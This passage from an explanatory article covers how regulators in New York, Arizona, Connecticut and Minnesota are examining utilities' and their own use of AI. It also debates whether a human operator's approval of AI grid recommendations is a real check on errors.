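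The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition clearly covers an assistant that recommends a switching action. Read literally, it less clearly covers a tool that only summarises a log. But the review covers generative AI and the commission is worried about invented information, so a utility would be unwise to leave such a tool off its list.

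The utilities' first replies contain little about control rooms. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and has controls to protect customer data. Neither reply mentions an assistant that explains grid decisions.

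Other states have started to ask similar questions. EE Power's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* (2026) describes an inquiry that Arizona's regulator opened in March, which covers planning, forecasting, storm response and purchasing. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator for a review, and the petition is still pending. They want details of each AI system, including how much human oversight it has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

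These inquiries should at least show where utilities use AI, which the public often can't find out now. They will show much less about errors unless regulators ask about them. A utility could truthfully write "An assistant summarises outages, and staff review every summary" without knowing how many false statements the staff miss. A regulator that wanted to know could ask for a sample of summaries along with the original records.

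### When the regulator uses a language model too

Regulators may also use language models to read what utilities send them. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which took effect in September 2025, sets detailed rules for its staff. For work on a particular case, staff may use AI only in a closed collection of documents from that case's official record, with no web search. They must check the AI's statements against the original filings and read the passages it cites.

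The policy also requires the lead analyst to read every comment in the record rather than rely on an AI summary, because a summary may leave out a point of view or give some positions too much weight. If staff use AI to help write a briefing paper in a way that could misrepresent the record, the paper must disclose how they used it and how they checked the result. These rules are stricter than a general instruction to review the output, but they limit how much time the AI can save because the lead analyst must still read every comment.

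The safeguards depend on which records the utility files. Suppose the town's utility sends only the summary from the morning after. Under Minnesota's rules, an analyst would compare the AI's answer with that filing and find that they match, but both would be wrong about the operator's review. The regulator would need the approval record to catch the error.

Control-room logs might also be off limits to the AI, because the policy bans staff from putting security information or other non-public data into any AI system. Staff would then have to read sensitive logs themselves or use conventional software.

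NAES, a company that sells compliance services, says NERC's comments raise the possibility of using AI to help review compliance data. If a utility's assistant writes a report and the regulator's assistant summarises it, an error could pass through both without a person checking it against the measurements.

### Whether human approval is a real check

Most of these rules and proposals rely on a person to approve what the AI suggests, which supporters see as a real safeguard. CISA argues that operators add context, catch errors and keep the skills they need in an emergency. For example, an operator may know that a crew is working on a line that the agent's data still show as available. She can refuse the advice, and her duty to the public gives her a reason to take the decision seriously.

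Critics reply that a human's approval often does more to settle who gets the blame than to catch errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. The design of eGridGPT gives this objection some support. Its designers keep a human in charge partly because the software can't be legally accountable, a reason that would apply even if the human caught no errors.

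Both sides could be right about different decisions. An operator can provide a real check if she has 10 minutes, independent measurements and the authority to refuse, but her approval adds very little if she has 20 seconds and sees only the assistant's paragraph.

A high approval rate doesn't show how many wrong recommendations an operator accepted. Suppose she accepts 398 of 400 recommendations, and the two she refuses are wrong. Her approval rate is 99.5% whether she caught every wrong recommendation or missed ten others. A regulator would learn more by asking the utility to include some wrong recommendations in simulator sessions and report how many the operators refused.

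Who should be held responsible for a wrong summary also depends on what the operator could see. In the town's example, the time of the data appeared only in the contingency results, which the operator didn't open. If the utility's procedure gave her time to open them, she shares responsibility. If it allowed her only 30 seconds to answer, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen and the procedure. NERC's standards hold the grid company responsible for operating the grid in either case, and the EU AI Act divides its duties between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system.

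CISA advises utilities to define these roles before an incident, and to have suppliers tell them about any sign that an AI system can give improper advice. A supplier might learn from another customer that its assistant sometimes presents old data as current. The town's utility would be mainly at fault if the supplier warned it and it did nothing, but if the supplier kept quiet, it would be unfair to blame only the operator who trusted the text.
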